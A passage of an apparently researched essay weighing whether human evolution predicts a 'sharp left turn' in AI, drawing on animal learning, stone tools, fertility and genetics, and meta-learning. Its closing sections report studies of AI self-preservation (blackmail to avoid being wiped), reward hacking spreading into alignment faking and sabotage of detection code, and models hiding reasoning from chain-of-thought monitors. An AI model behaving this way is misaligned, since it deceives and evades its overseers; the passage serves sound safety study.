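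All five successful observers had partners that squeezed past both tabs in a single movement. None of the five bees whose partners made two separate pushes learned anything. The successful observers tended to follow close behind their partners and so made much the same movement, which means they may not have needed to imitate in any demanding sense.

van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, worked with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts from a machine, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open against a spring, put the ball in, and let the drawer close. For three months the machine stood in each enclosure with about 75 balls around it. The chimpanzees certainly wanted the peanuts, since each group once broke off the lid and helped itself,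 but none of them worked the drawer. The researchers then trained one female in each group for about 20 minutes a day over eight days. During the next two months, 14 other chimpanzees learned the skill. One of them, Rachel, had watched only nine successes beforehand, while another, Renate, watched 406 and never learned.

The trained female may not fully explain why chimpanzees learned in the second phase, because the researchers also moved the machine to the edge of the enclosure and handed out the food themselves. But chimpanzees who had seen more successes learned sooner, as we would expect if watching helped. In the statistical analysis, the estimated share of learning due to others ranges from 18.5% to 100%. Van Leeuwen and colleagues leave open whether the chimpanzees copied the actions or learned something simpler, such as which objects mattered.

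In both studies, human trainers supplied the solution. The experiments show that bees and chimpanzees can learn things they couldn't work out alone, but they don't show that either species would make such discoveries itself and pass them on. Captive animals also have regular meals, free time and puzzles that they wouldn't find in the wild.

The bees are still a useful case for the accumulation version. In temperate regions, a bumblebee colony lasts for one season, and only young queens survive it, with little chance to have learned from experienced workers. Bumblebees learn quickly, get immediate feedback and can copy a two-step skill, but almost none of what they learn carries over from one year to the next. Pope would expect their abilities to stay where selection left them, and they apparently have. Bridges and colleagues suggest a second reason, closer to Kulveit's doubts about unused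 gains, that wild bees may seldom meet a problem that would reward such learning.

Some animal traditions build up without human trainers. In 1953 a young Japanese macaque named Imo began washing the sand off sweet potatoes in a stream. Within a decade, macaques were washing them in seawater between bites, perhaps for the taste, and by the 1980s some were digging pools where others could not steal their potatoes. In an experiment with homing pigeons, pairs found better routes when researchers kept replacing one bird with a newcomer than when the same two always flew together. A single pigeon could in principle have found those routes, and any macaque could probably have invented each way of washing a potato.

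None of these experiments bears on the proxy version. The researchers reward their subjects with sugar, peanuts or euros and assume that the subjects want these rewards, so the results can help explain how abilities grow but not why people's aims diverged from their fitness.

### Accumulation that stops

In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, Morgan and Feldman (2024) compare human culture with animal cultures and with two other ways in which parents influence their young. One is epigenetic inheritance, in which offspring receive chemical marks that alter how their cells use genes. The other is parental effects, such as hormones a mother passes to an embryo. They conclude that neither cumulative change nor accurate transmission, the features researchers have focused on, is unique to humans, so neither is likely to explain human success.

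In an interview reprinted by SciTechDaily, Morgan says that the other systems can accumulate changes but eventually run into constraints and stop, while human culture can keep going. According to The Conversation, human culture is also broader. Animal cultures affect a few activities, such as feeding and courtship, while people keep adding new ones, from clothing to storytelling.

The evidence that animal cultures accumulate at all is fairly recent. ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) mentions humpback whale songs, which spread between groups and grow more complex, and chimpanzee tool use, which has gone on for thousands and perhaps millions of years. Chimpanzees are the better example of a process that stops, because their tools are still simple after all that time. Researchers have followed whale songs for only a few decades, which is too short to tell a permanent halt from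 a temporary one.

If Morgan and Feldman are right, the accumulation version must say that each generation can keep extending what the last one knew without reaching a ceiling. Keeping and extending that knowledge isn't enough, because macaques do that too. In the retention model, the stronger requirement is met only when knowledge never levels off. The fourth premise of the sharp left turn argument also depends on this requirement, since a learner whose knowledge soon levels off will soon stop finding new options.

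Open-endedness describes how humans differ from other animals but doesn't explain the difference. The cause might be that people pass more information between generations, that they have language, or that they judge better which ideas to keep. Nobody can observe that a process will never stop, so the claim that the human process is open-ended rests on its not having stopped yet. For most of the past three million years, it would not have looked open-ended to someone observing the ancestors of modern people.

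### Three million years of stone tools

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, tried to date when toolmakers began to depend on inherited knowledge. They broke down the making of each tool into steps. Scientific American reports that a 2.6-million-year-old sharpened flake from Ethiopia took three steps. For comparison, they counted the steps in tools that needed no accumulated culture, which came from chimpanzees and other primates, from people with no experience of working stone, and from experiments in which flakes were struck off at random.

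ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives the ranges:

| Years ago | Steps per tool | Compared with tools that need no accumulated culture |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million to 1.8 million | 1 to 6 | Within their range |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 | 4 to 7 | Overlapping it, sometimes slightly above |
| Since 600,000 | 5 to 18 | Often far above |

The most complicated tools gained a single step over 2.7 million years, then 11 more over the next 600,000. Hearths, stone blades fixed to handles, and regular use of fire also appeared in the later period.

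The date is less certain than the general pattern. In his dissertation, *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, Paige (2022) compared 1,197 collections of tools and estimated that dependence on cumulative culture began about two million years ago. He found the best evidence for faster change within the past million years, but warned that the ages of many sites are uncertain and that recent sites are over-represented. This over-representation directly affects the table, because archaeologists who examine more sites from a period are more likely to find its most elaborate tools. The top of the range will therefore tend to rise toward the present even if nothing else changes.

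Step counts also miss some differences. *Measuring hierarchical structure across hominid percussive tool-use sequences* compared how actions fit together and found that chimpanzees followed fewer rules in each sequence than even the makers of Oldowan tools, which were simple early flakes and cores. Tool use may therefore have been changing while the number of steps stayed low.

Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, checked the dates of African Oldowan sites for gaps and found none long enough to suggest that people had lost the knowledge of toolmaking and had to rediscover it. One possible explanation is that toolmakers copied one another well for over a million years but improved their methods very little. *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* supports another, that individuals could work out how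 to strike flakes for themselves. The record would then be continuous whether or not anybody passed the method on.

Either way, the long period with little change is evidence against speed or feedback as a complete explanation. Early toolmakers learned far faster than selection worked, and they could see at once whether a blow had taken off a useful flake. Yet their tools barely improved for a couple of million years. Something then allowed improvements to build on one another. Accumulation fits this pattern better than speed or feedback does, but so does a gradual improvement in the learners. ASU News reports the view that early foraging with tools led to changes in brain size and lifespan that helped make the later improvements possible. We can't tell from stone tools whether people began to keep more of what they learned or became better at learning it.

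The timing makes the human turn look less sharp at its start. At 20 years per generation, 600,000 years is 30,000 generations, so each of those 11 extra steps took about 2,700 generations on average. Nobody alive at the time could have noticed a change. Farming began only about 12,000 years ago, after 98% of the period had passed. Accumulation began slowly enough for selection to respond to it, although the turn was abrupt on a scale of three million years and its last few thousand years were abrupt by any standard.

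This is only partly reassuring as a precedent. An observer would have had hundreds of thousands of years of warning, but only in the form of tools that took nine or ten steps to make instead of seven, and it is hard to see how anyone could have predicted spaceflight from that.

Those 30,000 generations also strengthen Kulveit's warning that children's talent for absorbing knowledge may be a result of culture. The teaching that Dean and colleagues saw among children at the puzzle box could be a result of culture too. Experiments on living children and apes compare the two ends of this history, so they can't show whether the talent or the culture came first.

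## Birth rates and genomes

The proxy version is about what people wanted, and stone tools only show what they could do. Researchers can use birth records to test whether people's aims have stopped serving their fitness, and DNA to test whether selection could have corrected those aims.

### Smaller families in richer countries

European fertility began to fall before 1800 in the earliest cases. *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions*, a study of Finland, dates the main decline in most European countries from the late nineteenth century to about 1970. Mothers typically had more than five children at the start of that period and fewer than three by the end. Since then, fertility has often dropped below two children per woman, under the roughly 2.1 a population needs to keep its size, and women have postponed their first child, from age 25 or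 earlier to about 30 in countries such as Germany and Spain.

Living standards rose throughout, so people could afford larger families than their ancestors could, but they had smaller ones. Other animals usually have more young when food is plentiful, and in many pre-industrial societies richer men had more children than poorer ones.

Colleran's *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (2016) compares evolutionary explanations for falling birth rates. One is adaptive lag, in which people never evolved a sense of the best family size, and modern contraception then separated sex from births. Another is that parents invest in their children's skills and, because the labour market rewards skill, have no obvious point at which to stop. In both explanations people pursue a proxy for reproduction, which is sex in the first and success in the second.

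A rival explanation is that small families are good for fitness, because a few rich and well-educated children eventually leave more descendants than many poor ones. If this is right, there is nothing left for the proxy version to explain. Testing it requires several generations of records.

### Four generations from Uppsala

Sweden has such records. *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) covers 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929. It includes information on their parents and traces all their registered descendants up to the end of 2009.

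The parents had 3.2 children on average, and the Uppsala cohort had 1.7. That comparison exaggerates the fall, because the researchers found the parents through a birth, so all of them had at least one child. Cohort members who had any children averaged 2.3, so family size among parents still fell by more than a quarter in one generation. The pill can't explain most of that fall. Women in the cohort had their first child at 24.6 on average, and the youngest were about 31 when American regulators approved the pill in 1960.

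Children from small families did better at school, more often went to university and earned more. Those from families with one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than those from families with seven or more. (A standard deviation measures how widely people differ. About two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average.) The advantage was largest in families that already had high status. Some of it lasted to the parents' great-grandchildren, but it faded over the generations. Parental family size explained 2% of the variation in the cohort's education and only 0.3% two generations later.

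None of this success produced extra descendants. Growing up in a small family did not make the later generations more likely to survive or marry, or lead them to have more children.

To estimate fitness, Goodman and colleagues calculated how many more children each living descendant of a cohort member could expect to have. They multiplied this number by the descendant's relatedness to the cohort member, which is a half for a child and a quarter for a grandchild. For example, a granddaughter who could expect 1.6 more children would add 0.4. The totals rose in an almost straight line with the number of children a cohort member had, up to the largest families. If having fewer children led to more descendants in later generations, the totals should have fallen beyond some family size, but they did not level off.

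So the Uppsala families' gains in status reduced their fitness, as the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan's theory predicts. He argues that people evolved to strive for wealth and standing because those who had them once had more surviving children. In a modern economy nearly every child survives anyway, while competing for standing takes far more resources. Status hasn't completely lost its link to having more children, though. In the Uppsala cohort itself, men from high-status families had more children than other men, mainly because men from low-status families were more often childless, but this difference was gone by the next generation.

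This evidence is observational, so couples who raised eight children may have differed from other couples in ways the registers don't show. It also comes from one region of a country with a strong welfare state. But studies of other European and American populations, which followed only the next generation, also found no sign that growing up in a large family harmed children's later reproduction.

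### Is selection acting on any of this?

People who have more children pass on more of their genes, so if genes influence family size at all, selection should already be happening. Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, looked for it in Iceland, where genealogical records are almost complete. They gave each person a polygenic score for time spent in education, which adds up the tiny effects of many genetic variants. The score explained only 3.7% of the differences between Icelanders in how long they stayed in education.

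Among 109,120 people born between 1910 and 1975, women whose score was one standard deviation above average had 0.084 fewer children, and men had 0.054 fewer. High scorers mostly started having children later. The whole difference came from fewer births to women aged 21 or younger and men aged 22 or younger, since high scorers made up after 30 for the children they hadn't had in their twenties. The pattern remained among people with the same amount of schooling, so delays from attending university don't fully explain it. Kong and colleagues suspect that the score also reflects a tendency to plan ahead and wait for rewards.

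As a result, the average score fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade. The score measures only part of the genetic influence on education, and the total influence might be falling two to three times as fast. At the measured pace, a change of one standard deviation would take about 1,000 years, which is quick for evolution.

The genetic trend is very slow compared with changes in how people live. Kong and colleagues estimate that it would lower average IQ by 0.04 points per decade, or by 0.3 if they extrapolate to the variants they could not measure. Measured IQ scores in other countries rose by about 3 points per decade between 1932 and 1978, ten times the larger estimate, and many researchers attribute that rise to changed surroundings.

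The trend also barely changes the birth rate. People whose score is one standard deviation higher have about 0.07 fewer children, so a fall of 0.010 standard deviations per decade adds less than a thousandth of a child per person. Education is only one of many traits that affect family size, but the Icelandic data show that selection on behaviour can be clearly present and still very weak.

### Ten thousand years of corrections

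In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East and 6,438 modern people. They looked for genetic variants that became steadily more or less common in a way that migration and chance could not explain. They found 479 separate places in the genome where selection was more than 99% likely, almost all of it within the past 10,000 years. Earlier studies of this kind had found about 20 at most.

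They measured the strength of selection with a coefficient, *s*. If *s* is 1%, the ratio of copies of the favoured variant to those of its alternative grows by about 1% per generation. The median *s* was 0.86%. At that strength, a variant carried on 10% of chromosomes would take about 255 generations, or about 7,000 years, to reach 50%. The most strongly selected variants spread faster. One that raises the risk of coeliac disease went from near zero to about 20% in 4,000 years, presumably because it protected against some infection.

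Several of these changes look like selection responding to problems people had created for themselves. Alcoholic drinks, like ice cream, are a human invention that appeals to an evolved taste for pleasure. Akbari and colleagues found selection of 2.3% per generation for a variant that today lowers the risk of alcoholism. At that rate, the ratio of copies of this variant to copies of the alternative doubles in about 30 generations, or nearly 900 years. Variants that today predict more body fat also became less common after farming began, by about one standard deviation in total over 10,000 years. This fits the old idea that storing fat easily helped hunter-gatherers but harmed farmers, although skeletons show that early farmers often went hungry too.

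Akbari and colleagues warn that a variant may have spread for reasons unrelated to what it does today. For example, variants that now predict more years of education became more common over the same 10,000 years, but mostly before 2,000 years ago, when hardly anyone went to school. Whatever trait selection favoured then, it has since acted against the same kind of variants in Iceland. The Icelandic decline is about 16 times as fast as the ancient rise, but some of that difference is expected because, as with Perreault's pots and jaws, change measured over decades looks faster than change measured over millennia.

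Selection has probably been able to adjust human appetites to new circumstances. Its adjustments took hundreds or thousands of years, and the clearest ones concern disease. Where behaviour changed, the effect was spread across so many places in the genome that the signal disappeared only after Akbari and colleagues left out hundreds of them.

### A recovery by 2100?

Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, expect a much quicker correction. The United Nations assumes that once a country has been through the fall in fertility, its birth rate will settle around a long-term average. Collins and Page replaced this assumption with a standard formula from animal breeding:

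change in fertility per generation = *h*² × (*θ* − *f*).

*f* is the average number of children per woman, and *θ* is the average size of the family that a child grows up in. These differ because large families contain more children. If one family has one child and another has three, the average family has two children, but the average child grows up in a family with 2.5 children. The heritability, *h*², is the share of the differences in family size that comes from genes. Estimates for modern populations mostly fall between 0.2 and 0.4. Collins and Page used 0.3 and a generation of 30 years.

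They also assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a common description of counts that vary at random, which makes *θ* always one more than *f*. The formula therefore adds 0.3 children per generation, whatever the starting point. This raises projected fertility for the end of this century from 1.82 to 2.21 for the world and from 1.83 to 2.46 for Europe.

The formula's weakness is that, apart from random variation, it allows fertility in these countries only to rise. Birth rates in developed countries have not followed that pattern over the past half century. Collins and Page admit that new ways of living could delay the recovery, and they cite simulations in which a steady supply of new lifestyles keeps fertility low indefinitely. Their figure is better read as an upper limit on how much selection might raise fertility than as a forecast.

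The table compares these rates, assuming a generation of 29 years for the genetic data, which is between the average ages at which Icelandic mothers (27.5) and fathers (30) had children.

| What changed | Change per generation | Over a longer time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family size among Swedish parents | 0.9 fewer children | – | Goodman and colleagues |
| Fertility, if genes alone drive it | 0.3 more children | 3 generations to undo the Swedish fall | Collins and Page |
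| Icelandic education score | 0.03 standard deviations lower | 1 standard deviation in 1,000 years | Kong and colleagues |
| Genetic score for body fat | 0.003 standard deviations lower | 1 standard deviation in nearly 10,000 years | Akbari and colleagues |

On the most favourable estimate, selection would take about 90 years to reverse what one generation of Swedes did, and on the others it would take far longer.

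### "Could not" or "has not yet"

Carlsmith points out that nobody had the concept of inclusive fitness, but this does not explain why a better proxy, such as an overwhelming desire for many surviving children, did not spread. Danish twin studies that Collins and Page describe suggest an answer. Genes explained almost none of the differences in family size among women who had their children before fertility fell, but as much as 40 to 50% during the fall.

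A likely reason is that wanting children made little difference while sex led to births anyway. A woman who wanted a large family would have had about as many children as one who didn't, so selection did not favor the desire. People gained control over their fertility only a few generations ago. Sex drive then became a poor proxy for reproduction, and people who wanted more children began to leave more descendants.

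So, at least for the desire for children, it is more accurate to say that selection has not yet kept up than that it could not. The proxy version therefore depends more on how fast circumstances changed than it first appears to. If people's circumstances had changed over 10,000 years instead of 100, selection might well have kept up, as it apparently did in part with alcohol.

But selection can restore the birth rate without bringing people's aims any closer to fitness. One commenter on an essay by Jacob Cannell points out that men who tend to forget condoms are probably becoming more common too. Selection can favor forgetfulness as readily as a love of children, so fertility could recover in a population that still pursues sex and comfort. The Icelandic data fit either kind of change, since high scorers had fewer children only because they had fewer at young ages.

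### What counts as failure

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares (2022) separates two claims that he thinks people confuse. The first, which he hopes is uncontroversial, is that humans don't literally optimise for inclusive genetic fitness and regularly give some of it up for other things they value. The second is that if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good. The Uppsala records support the first claim, whether or not the parents thought they were making a trade. They are not evidence for or against the second, which depends on how much is lost when a value is only one among many.

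Cannell's essay, *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, rejects the idea that evolution failed. He would score a species by how many copies of its genes exist. If a typical great ape species scores 1, humans score more than 10,000. He says Soares is complaining about one detail of the design while ignoring the result. Cannell adds that some people, such as the old nobility with its concern for bloodlines, do consciously pursue something like fitness, and that their genes would have spread if everything else had failed.

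Cannell also argues that if intelligence tended to make a species stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations, built by clever dinosaurs or elephants that then died out, but we find none. This is weak evidence, because there would also be no ruins if no earlier species ever came close to building a civilisation. He also concedes that a species that had died out this way wouldn't be here to discuss it.

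The main objection in the comments is that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, and doesn't add up a species' genes. The commenter TekhneMakre imagines two genes. Gene A makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than others, but every copy of it makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. Gene B does the reverse.

Suppose couples without gene A have 2 surviving children and couples with it have 2.02, but as the gene spreads it lowers everyone's fertility by up to 20%. Carriers always have 1% more children than the rest, so the gene spreads until everybody has it. Couples then average about 1.6 children, and the population shrinks. Selection removes gene B, even though it would have made the species more numerous.

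Cannell answers that species compete as well as genes, and that organisms have evolved many defences against genes that spread at their hosts' expense. A gene like A could therefore lose in the end. Another commenter partly supports him, saying that some lineages have always left more descendant species than others. TekhneMakre replies that nearly all of evolution's power to shape organisms comes from competition within the gene pool, and that anyone can make a search look successful by waiting for an extreme result and then declaring it the goal.

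The objection seems right here. Human motives came from competition among people, and would have evolved in much the same way if chimpanzees had been a thousand times more numerous. The large human population shows that these motives have been compatible with success so far, but population size did not select for them.

The same reasoning weakens a popular argument on Soares's side. If fitness is relative, a falling birth rate is not a failure by itself. When every couple goes from six children to two, nobody's genes become more or less common relative to anyone else's. The straight line in the Uppsala data is better evidence. Cohort members with more children left more descendants at every family size, so someone who wanted above all to spread their genes would have had far more than the average of 1.7 children, but few people did.

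Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, has asked whether people have really forsaken natural selection. They haven't stopped reproducing. About three quarters of the Uppsala cohort had children, even counting those who died young, but most of them had no drive to have as many as they could.

*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* rejects the question. It argues that "evolution optimized humans for fitness" is convenient shorthand but technically incorrect, and that it is misleading to cite contraception as proof that people departed from the goal. In Akbari's results, for example, selection pushed one variant linked to tuberculosis from almost nothing to 9%, then back down to 3% over the past 3,000 years, probably as different diseases came and went. Selection favoured resistance to particular diseases, not a trait called "fitness",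 and *s* measured how strongly it was acting at each stage. It likewise favoured hunger, lust and ambition where these helped people reproduce, and people today still have all three.

The essay's alternative title makes the stronger claim that evolution suggests "robust rather than fragile generalization". That is fair to the drives themselves, which have kept their character through enormous changes in circumstances. But they have lost much of their effect, and anyone who cares about the effect will be less reassured. The disagreement is partly about words. *Deprecated: Some humans are fitness maximizers*, a rebuttal to Soares, ends with its author unsure what a maximizer is.

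### Two training runs

*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* raises a different problem with using these data as a warning. Pope objects that ancient and modern people are separate training runs, not one trained system in new surroundings, and the records fit this rather well. Swedish family size fell between one generation and the next, and the children had grown up in a very different society from their parents. The variants linked to schooling did well in one environment and badly in another. In both cases, similar genes produced different behaviour because people had learned in different conditions.

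The separation isn't complete, however. Every woman in the Uppsala cohort was an adult when the pill appeared, so any who took it were responding to a new option with aims they had already learned. This is a mild example, because the pill may simply have given them what they had wanted all along.

A more serious difficulty is that the two runs share a reward system. Pope says that reward signals train people throughout their lives. Selection built the system that produces those signals in conditions where pleasure and standing led to descendants. Each new person learns from the same signals under new conditions and turns out differently. On this view, Pope is right that no trained person has to misapply an old lesson, but the reward system no longer produces the results it once did. The closest case in AI would be a company that trains each new model with an old scoring scheme on tasks the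 scheme wasn't designed for, although the company could revise the scheme between runs.

Mowshowitz, who is not reassured by separate training runs, also denies that human culture was ever unsupervised. Fitness has always limited it, he says. Monastic movements, for example, have no children and can grow only by recruiting other people's. He thinks this control worked much better when culture changed slowly, and the rates support him. If selection can raise family size by at most about 0.3 children per generation, a culture that lowers it by the same amount each generation will cancel the gain. Among the Uppsala families, it fell by three times that amount in one generation.

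## Experiments on AI training

Human evolution happened once, so nobody can check whether selection would have kept people's aims closer to fitness if their culture had changed more slowly. But AI developers can train the same model several times, vary one part of the training each time, and compare the results. Pope's list of what a developer would have to do to repeat the human case suggests which parts to vary.

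### Pope's three conditions

According to *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the developer would have to:

1. build an inner optimizer (a learning process inside the system) whose own objective makes no mention of human values;
2. give it billions of times more optimization than the outer loop gets;
3. let it run without any supervision, limits or intervention from the outer loop.

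In humans, the inner optimizer is the brain. None of the signals it learns from refer to inclusive genetic fitness. By Pope's count, it makes about a billion updates for each step of selection. Selection does not stop a young person from picking up a habit that will leave them childless. Pope thinks a developer could hardly repeat this by accident, because the inner optimizer would be easy to find as the part of the system that updates itself about a billion times as often as the outer loop.

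Mowshowitz thinks this list demands too much. In his view, an inner optimizer is just as dangerous if nobody built it on purpose or noticed it. He doubts that its advantage has to be in the billions, since it only needs to be better than the outer loop at the things that matter. Supervision doesn't have to be absent either, he argues, because weak supervision would fail too.

The size of the advantage affects how abruptly abilities rise (prediction a) much more than it affects whether the intended goals keep up (prediction c). If a system makes 100 lasting changes to itself every day and its overseers can check 20 of them, the system is only five times as fast as its overseers, but after a year it has made 29,200 unchecked changes.

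Pope has a better case on abruptness. Animals lost nearly everything they learned, so they had an enormous amount to gain once some of it survived. AI developers train each new model from scratch, but each one uses several times as much computing power as the last. If the factor is ten, all the earlier models together used about 11% of what the newest one uses, so even perfect reuse of their training would be a modest gain. Pope also doubts that all of OpenAI's work tuning GPT-4's design used as much computing power as the final training run.

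### A slow loop that produces a fast one

In 2016, researchers deliberately built one learner inside another with a method called RL-squared, which uses slow reinforcement learning to train a network that learns quickly by itself. For example, each task might be a row of slot machines with unknown odds. The slow algorithm trains the network on many rows, changing its weights slightly each time. The network also has a memory that lasts while it plays a single row. After training, the researchers freeze the weights and present a new row. The network tries several machines and settles on the one that pays best, using only its memory.

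*Advanced Reinforcement Learning and Its Connections with Brain Neuroscience* calls the two stages meta-training and meta-testing. The slow stage gives the network expectations about what a new task will probably be like, which *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* describes as a prior over tasks. Someone who knows ten card games learns an eleventh quickly for much the same reason.

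Another method, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, looks for starting weights that are a short step away from good weights for any task in a family:

θ′ = θ + α × *g*.

Here θ is the starting weights, *g* is the direction that improves performance on the new task, and α is the step size. The inner loop takes this step to produce θ′, and the outer loop evaluates θ by how well θ′ performs. Pope reports that the inner loop used 10 to 40 times more computing power, which makes the method a small model of the imbalance he describes. But he adds that Raghu and colleagues found in 2019 that they could remove almost all, or even all, of the inner loop and get about the same performance. The starting weights already contained most of what the tasks required.

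A powerful inner learning loop is much less necessary when the outer loop can set every weight directly. Natural selection could not do this, because the genome is too small to hold what an adult knows. However, the new tasks in these experiments closely resembled the old ones, and an inner loop is more useful when a task is really unfamiliar.

### A learning rule that no person designed

Searching for the learning rule itself is a closer parallel to natural selection. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) had a program work out both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from those predictions. They trained the rule only in toy environments, but agents that used it learned to play Atari games with some success.

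Much the same team published a far stronger rule in *Nature* in 2025. It came from training agents on 57 Atari games and beat earlier rules that people had designed for that benchmark. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), the rule also worked in games outside the search, such as NetHack, and a wider range of training environments produced a better rule. Agents that use the rule make predictions that don't match any concept people already had. According to Google DeepMind's project page, *disco rl*, these predictions pick up upcoming large rewards and changes in how varied the agent's choices will be.

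In 2023, Pope dismissed two-level training with a very large imbalance as inefficient. The 2025 result shows that two-level training can be worthwhile, but its imbalance is still far below the billions he described. *GREMLIN* (2026), a smaller project that follows DeepMind's procedure, reports that DeepMind's agents lived for 20 million to 200 million steps before fresh ones replaced them. The best rule from the Atari games took about 34 billion steps in total, or between 170 and 1,700 lifetimes.

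*GREMLIN* used 181.8 million steps to train agents and another 43 million to measure their performance so that the outer loop could improve. The inner loop got about four times as much experience as the outer loop. The outer loop also had much better information than natural selection has, because it could calculate how a small change to the rule would have affected each agent's learning.

But this ratio describes only the search. Afterwards, the researchers freeze the rule and can train new agents with it for as long as they like. In *GREMLIN*'s tests, the new agents learned for 4 million steps, four times as long as any agent lived during the search. The outer loop had stopped, as in Byrnes's story about the demigod who leaves, so comparing the two loops' speeds makes little sense. Pope's second condition is easy to meet in this sense, and meeting it did no harm here because the games still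 provided the score that the researchers cared about.

These experiments leave out accumulation. Pope says that a two-level process would *necessarily* go through a sharp left turn once each inner learner could build on the progress of the one before. DeepMind's agents cannot do this, since each new agent inherits the rule but none of its predecessors' knowledge. The games also don't change in response to what the agents learn. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) points out that when two learners cooperate, whatever one learns alters the situation the other has to learn from. People have learned under this condition throughout their history.

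### What one reward can teach

A language model learns directly from the content of the text it trains on, whereas natural selection cannot pass an animal's experiences to its young through genes. The model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) and receives a correction every time, so a passage of 10,000 tokens supplies 10,000 corrections.

Developers now train models to reason at length before they answer. The model works through the problem in writing, in a chain of thought, and the developers may reward only the final answer. One commenter on Pope's essay asked whether extremely long chains of thought on hard problems more or less meet the essay's three conditions, since the model does a great deal within the chain and nobody intervenes until it ends.

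When developers only mark answers right or wrong, training closely resembles natural selection in how little information each attempt provides. An attempt provides at most one bit, however long the chain of reasoning was, and only about 0.08 bits on average if the model solves the problem once in 100 attempts. Similarly, the only information natural selection uses from an animal's whole life is a count of its descendants.

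However, the reward is only one part of the update. In the simplest form of the usual method,

change in weights = learning rate × reward × *G*,

where *G* is the direction that makes every step the model took in that attempt more likely. A successful attempt therefore affects the weights token by token. It is as if a fox that survived the winter could pass on to her cubs the exact route she took to the henhouse. Selection can only make the fox's genes more common.

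The formula's weakness is that it treats every step in an attempt alike. When an attempt succeeds, training makes its wrong turns more likely, along with the insight that corrected them. Over many attempts, the effect on useless steps tends to cancel out because they appear in failures as well as successes. But training still reinforces any step that reliably leads to reward, even one the developers would hate, such as editing a programming test in order to pass it.

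Another commenter gave two reasons why a chain of thought is unlike an animal's life. Developers can train on the chain's contents as well as its result, and the model's weights persist from one chain to the next, along with whatever they already represent about human values.

The second reason seems sound, though a model can represent human values without acting on them. The first describes an advantage that developers may be wise not to use. They can supervise the content of a model's inner process, which natural selection never could, but the more they train on that content, the less they can trust it. If training penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions cheating, the model may stop cheating, or it may keep cheating without mentioning it, and developers would lose one of their best ways of noticing the problem.

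The same commenter expected developers to move away from readable reasoning, because human language isn't the best medium for every problem. Recent models show signs of something similar. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic therefore wants better ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

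Pope's third condition is thus a matter of degree, and these models have moved somewhat closer to meeting it, but they are still far from meeting his second. Pope's count of brain updates in one generation is about 126,000 times the number of tokens in a 10,000-token chain. What a model works out in a successful chain also does reach its weights, so there is no large amount of lost learning to recover.

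### Cheating that spread to other behaviour

Training can also produce an aim that matches the intended one only in the situations the training covered. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. In the standard example, which became well known in 2022, they trained an agent on the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It was still just as good at jumping over obstacles, but it had learned the wrong aim. Reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level had always coincided in training, as sex and births did for most of human history.

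In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported a more worrying result in a large language model than the harmless proxy that agent had learned in a toy game. They first gave the model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks from the company's own training, chosen because such cheating worked on them. This is called reward hacking, since it earns the reward without doing the job.

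The model learned to cheat, as the researchers intended. Around the same time, it began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

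The researchers also found an odd remedy. If they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The rewarded behaviour was much the same in both cases, so the difference seems to lie in what the cheating implied about the kind of system the model was. (Someone who bluffs at poker doesn't usually become a liar elsewhere.)

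This result partly supports the proxy version, because it is evidence that rewarding behaviour can produce aims the developers didn't intend. But the reward was faulty from the start and the model generalised broadly from it, whereas the proxy version concerns a once reliable proxy that fails in new surroundings. The remedy, explaining to the model what the reward means, also has no equivalent in natural selection.

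### Five times fewer bad choices for the same refusals

Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail in fictional tests. In one test, the model reads a company's email and learns that an employee named Kyle is having an affair and is about to have the model wiped. Two other tests let it sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 took the bad option 22% of the time on average across the three tests.

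Kutasov and colleagues traced the problem to a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. They think that outside such conversations, the model relied on what it had learned from its original training text, including science fiction about dangerous machines. In one test, it behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

They then tried several kinds of extra training on the same model:

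| Extra training data | Tokens | Bad choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in dilemmas like the tests | About 30 million | 15% |
| Similar refusals, with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | 1% |
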